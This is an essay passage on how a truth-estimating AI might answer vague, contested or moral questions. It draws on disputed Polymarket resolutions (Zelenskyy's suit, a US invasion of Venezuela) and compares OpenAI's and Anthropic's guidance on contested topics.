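On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president, who usually appeared in military-style clothing, wore a dark tailored jacket, a buttoned shirt and trousers to a NATO summit in late June. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't because the pieces didn't match or because he wore no tie.

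Bankless notes that an identical market for May had resolved to "No", although Zelensky wore a similar black outfit then too.

Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that in disputes over proposals from 25 and 30 June, more than 92% of the voting power went to "No Suit Yet", which left open whether Zelenskyy would still wear a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market resolved to "Yes" on 1 July and that this resolution was also disputed. For the last vote, on a dispute from 4 July, *Market Resolution and Response* gives 93.25% for "No", 5.44% for "Yes" and 0.02% for "Unknown / 50-50". The market closed at "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

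Votes are weighted by how many tokens each voter holds, and angry traders accused large holders of manipulating the result. One complained that countless reputable outlets had called the outfit a suit. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected the claims of manipulation.

Everyone had seen the photographs, so nobody lacked evidence about the outfit, just as everyone can know that a man is exactly 183 cm tall. "Yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final days. That price reflected the traders' estimate of how the token holders would vote, not a probability of at most 0.2 that Zelensky had worn a suit. A trader who was certain that the outfit was a suit could sensibly have sold "Yes" at 10 cents after seeing the earlier votes.

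The "50-50" option pays each side half a dollar, as a ticket on a half-true statement would. Almost nobody chose it, though it arguably described the jacket best.

### Did the United States invade Venezuela?

Unlike the suit market, which left its key word undefined, Polymarket's market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela included a definition. It had several contracts with different deadlines, and each would resolve to "Yes" if the US "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" before its deadline, according to a consensus of credible sources.

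On 3 January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound in Caracas. The raid killed 75 people, and President Trump said that the US would "run" the country. Polymarket then said in a note that Trump's statement did not "alone qualify the snatch-and-extract mission to capture Maduro as an invasion". Quartz reports that the price of "Yes" fell below 5 cents. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million, and some accused the company of redefining words after the fact.

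Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* describes the market as settled, but Polymarket had then only refused to resolve it to "Yes". An invasion could still have happened before the remaining deadlines. The contracts for 31 January and 31 March 2026 both ended at "No", according to the Polymarket data displayed in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*.

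A related market, on whether US forces would be in Venezuela by a given date, did not have this problem. According to Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?*, a "Yes" required active military personnel to enter the country's land territory. Special forces counted, but intelligence operatives, contractors and diplomatic visitors did not, and neither did entering Venezuelan waters or airspace. The contract for 31 January resolved to "Yes".

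The same raid therefore produced a "Yes" and a "No", and each seems correct under its own rule. The answer under one rule depends on where soldiers were, and under the other on what their government intended. Defining "invade" shifted the argument to the meaning of "intended" and "control". The same thing happened in June 2026 to a $345 million market on peace with Iran, when people disagreed about whether an interim agreement met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. The decision was up to the token holders, nine of whom controlled half the votes, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

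A resolution rule gives users a number that somebody can eventually score, but they have to accept the rule's definition of the word. Whoever writes or interprets the rule can also make a value judgement that few users notice. Someone who sees only "US invades Venezuela: No" could easily conclude that the raid wasn't an invasion in the ordinary sense, a question the market never settled.

### Reporting who says so

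The substitution is easier to miss when the system reports opinions. Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong, and the system instead estimates the probability of "Most medical ethicists condemn assisted dying". This statement is determinate once someone decides who counts as a medical ethicist, and surveys provide good evidence about it.

Suppose that 60% of a random sample of 1,000 ethicists condemn assisted dying. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the system should assign a probability above 0.99 to the statement that most ethicists condemn it. A user who takes this as the answer to the original question will think that assisted dying is almost certainly wrong, even though the experts are divided 60 to 40. The probability is high because the survey was big enough to show which side is larger. A bigger survey with the same split would bring it even closer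 to 1 without making the moral case any stronger.

The substitution is less of a problem for a medical claim. If 95% of cardiologists think that a drug prevents heart attacks, that is good evidence that it does, because trial results influence their opinions. The system can therefore use their agreement to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about whether moral facts influence moral opinions in a similar way.

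Reporting opinions keeps the answer checkable and lets the system avoid judging the moral question, but the system must still choose whose opinions to report. The majority view on assisted dying might differ among doctors, priests and terminally ill patients. At a minimum, the system should print the statement it scored next to the number, so that readers don't mistake a 0.99 about people's opinions for the probability that assisted dying is wrong.

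### A probability for each definition

A system can stay closer to the question by answering it once for each definition. For the raid on Caracas, it might give 0.99 for "US forces entered Venezuela without its government's consent" and 0.10 for "The US began an offensive intended to control part of Venezuela". Users can then see that they agree about what US forces did and disagree only about the definition. A single market or a weighted average of the two numbers would not show this.

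This also works for moral standards. "This policy breaks the rule against lying to patients" can have a probability even if no moral claim is true, as long as the rule is precise enough. A principle such as "Treat people with respect" would need further definitions.

Giving a probability for each reading also produces a number of answers that grows quickly. A sentence with three contested words, each with three definitions, has 27 readings, which is too many to show a user. The system has to choose a few, and most people will probably remember the one listed first. The list also doesn't help a user who wants to know which standard is right.

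### A lower and an upper probability

A range is more compact. For the raid, it would run from 0.10 to 0.99, and nobody would have to weight the definitions. But somebody would still have to decide which definitions are admissible, and a single eccentric one can widen the range a lot.

As with "tall", the system should also report whether the range is wide because the evidence is limited or because the word is vague, since waiting for more news is worthwhile only in the first case.

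Ranges are awkward to act on and to grade. If a sanctions law applies to any country that has "probably" invaded another, an official with this range has to choose which end to use based on which mistake would be worse. A system that always answered "between 0 and 1" would never be wrong, so developers also have to reward narrow ranges and decide how to weigh narrowness against the risk of being wrong.

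### Declining to answer

If a question has no true answer, the most honest reply may be to say so rather than give a number that estimates nothing. But that reply is also a substantive claim, and it can be disputed. For example, a system that won't assign a probability to "Torture is wrong" because the statement has no truth value is taking a non-cognitivist position, which most philosophers would say is mistaken.

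Bengio and colleagues formally define the Scientist AI's "noprediction" output only for answers that would add too much risk of harm. In a remark, they also mention abstaining when a statement's meaning is unclear, but they give no definition or threshold for this.

They also define a classifier that returns "True" for probabilities close enough to 1, "False" for those close enough to 0, and "Unknown" for the rest. None of these labels is reserved for statements that are not determinate. "Unknown" would cover both "the coin landed heads" when no one has seen the coin and "he is tall" when the man is 183 cm, while a moral claim with a probability of 0.97 might be classified as "True".

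Using "noprediction" for invalid questions as well as dangerous ones would be confusing. The formal paper encodes it as a single bit of the released answer, which leaves no room for a reason, so a user who got it in reply to "Red is the best color" might think the system had judged the statement dangerous. When an answer really is dangerous, there is good reason to say little. If the system readily gives low probabilities to toxin recipes that don't work, then withholding an answer hints that a recipe does work. For an invalid question, though, an explanation is usually harmless and is the most useful thing the system can offer.

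A separate output for invalid questions would have to report at least:

- which words cause the problem
- what kind of problem it is, such as a missing date, an ambiguous word, a borderline case or a sentence that may state no fact
- whether more evidence or a clarification from the user could fix it
- how confident the system is that the question is invalid
- the nearest valid statements, with their probabilities.

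For Zelensky's outfit, the system might report that "suit" is the unclear word, that the clothes fit some ordinary definitions and not others, and that more photographs won't help. The system's confidence matters most for moral claims. For "Torture is wrong", it could report its probability that moral claims have truth values and, separately, its probability that torture is wrong if they do. Reporting both is better than choosing for the user how to combine them.

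### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers of ordinary chatbots have written rules for answering contested questions. None of these rules requires a probability, but they combine several of the same forms of answer.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a guide to how its models should behave, OpenAI asked them to present different schools of thought on most moral questions without taking a stance. It made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, which models should clearly call wrong. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier update also told models not to steer users by emphasising some perspectives and leaving out others. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, including honesty and human agency,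 and relies more on the model's judgement where the instructions don't cover a case.

Anthropic's approach to politics is similar. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", in which a position's supporters would accept the description as their own. On ethics, Anthropic's constitution for Claude differs from OpenAI's 2025 rules. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a good and wise agent who can handle moral uncertainty, and in the constitution it asks Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open empirical ones. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the constitution's list of honesty requirements, which include being calibrated.

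OpenAI's 2025 rule gives the model a verdict on torture, while Anthropic's constitution leaves the question to the model's judgement. Both approaches seem reasonable for an assistant that people talk to, but neither would suit a truth-estimating AI without changes. OpenAI's exception is the company's own moral judgement, and although nearly all its users probably share it, a Predictor that copied it would be reporting its developer's view as a fact about the world. Calibration normally means that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true, but nobody can check this for moral claims because they never resolve.

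The advice to use neutral terms has limits too. Polymarket called the operation in Caracas a "snatch-and-extract mission", and an angry trader called it a kidnapping and a military incursion. "Raid" is milder than some of these, but a Venezuelan whose relatives died in the operation might not find the word neutral.

### An answer for each kind of statement

The best form depends on why the statement is hard to answer. The probabilities below come from the examples in earlier sections.

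| Kind of statement | Example | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dated event | "It rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030" | One probability, with the station, minimum amount and time zone |
| Mathematical | "The trillion-trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7" | 0.1, until someone computes the digit |
| Indexical | "The office is closed today" | One probability, after filling in the office and the date |
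| Self-locating | "The coin landed heads", when Sleeping Beauty asks | 1/2 for the coin, and separately the 1/3 of wakings that follow heads |
| Open future | "The coin will land heads" | 0.5, as a forecast of the toss and not of a fact that already exists |
| Conditional | "If it lands even, it lands six" | 1/3, labelled as a conditional probability |
| Self-fulfilling | "There will be a run on the bank" | Both consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, and an estimate for the case where the system publishes nothing |
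| About its own answer | "The probability you output for this statement is below one half" | Decline, and explain that no output can match the truth value |
| Ambiguous | "The crane will be gone by Friday" | Ask which crane, or give 0.9 for the machine and 0.1 for the bird |
| Vague | "A man of 183 cm is tall" | Say that he is a borderline case, and that more evidence won't help |
| Contested concept | "India was a democracy in 2024" | One probability for each named definition |
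| Mixed fact and value | "The new shift rules made warehouse workers worse off" | 0.02 by income, 0.69 by life satisfaction and 0.98 by days of illness |
| Moral | "Torture is wrong" | One probability for each named moral standard, and a note that philosophers disagree about whether there is a further fact |
| Taste | "Red is the best color" | Decline, and offer an estimate of how many people prefer red |
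| Not a claim | "Hello!" | Decline |
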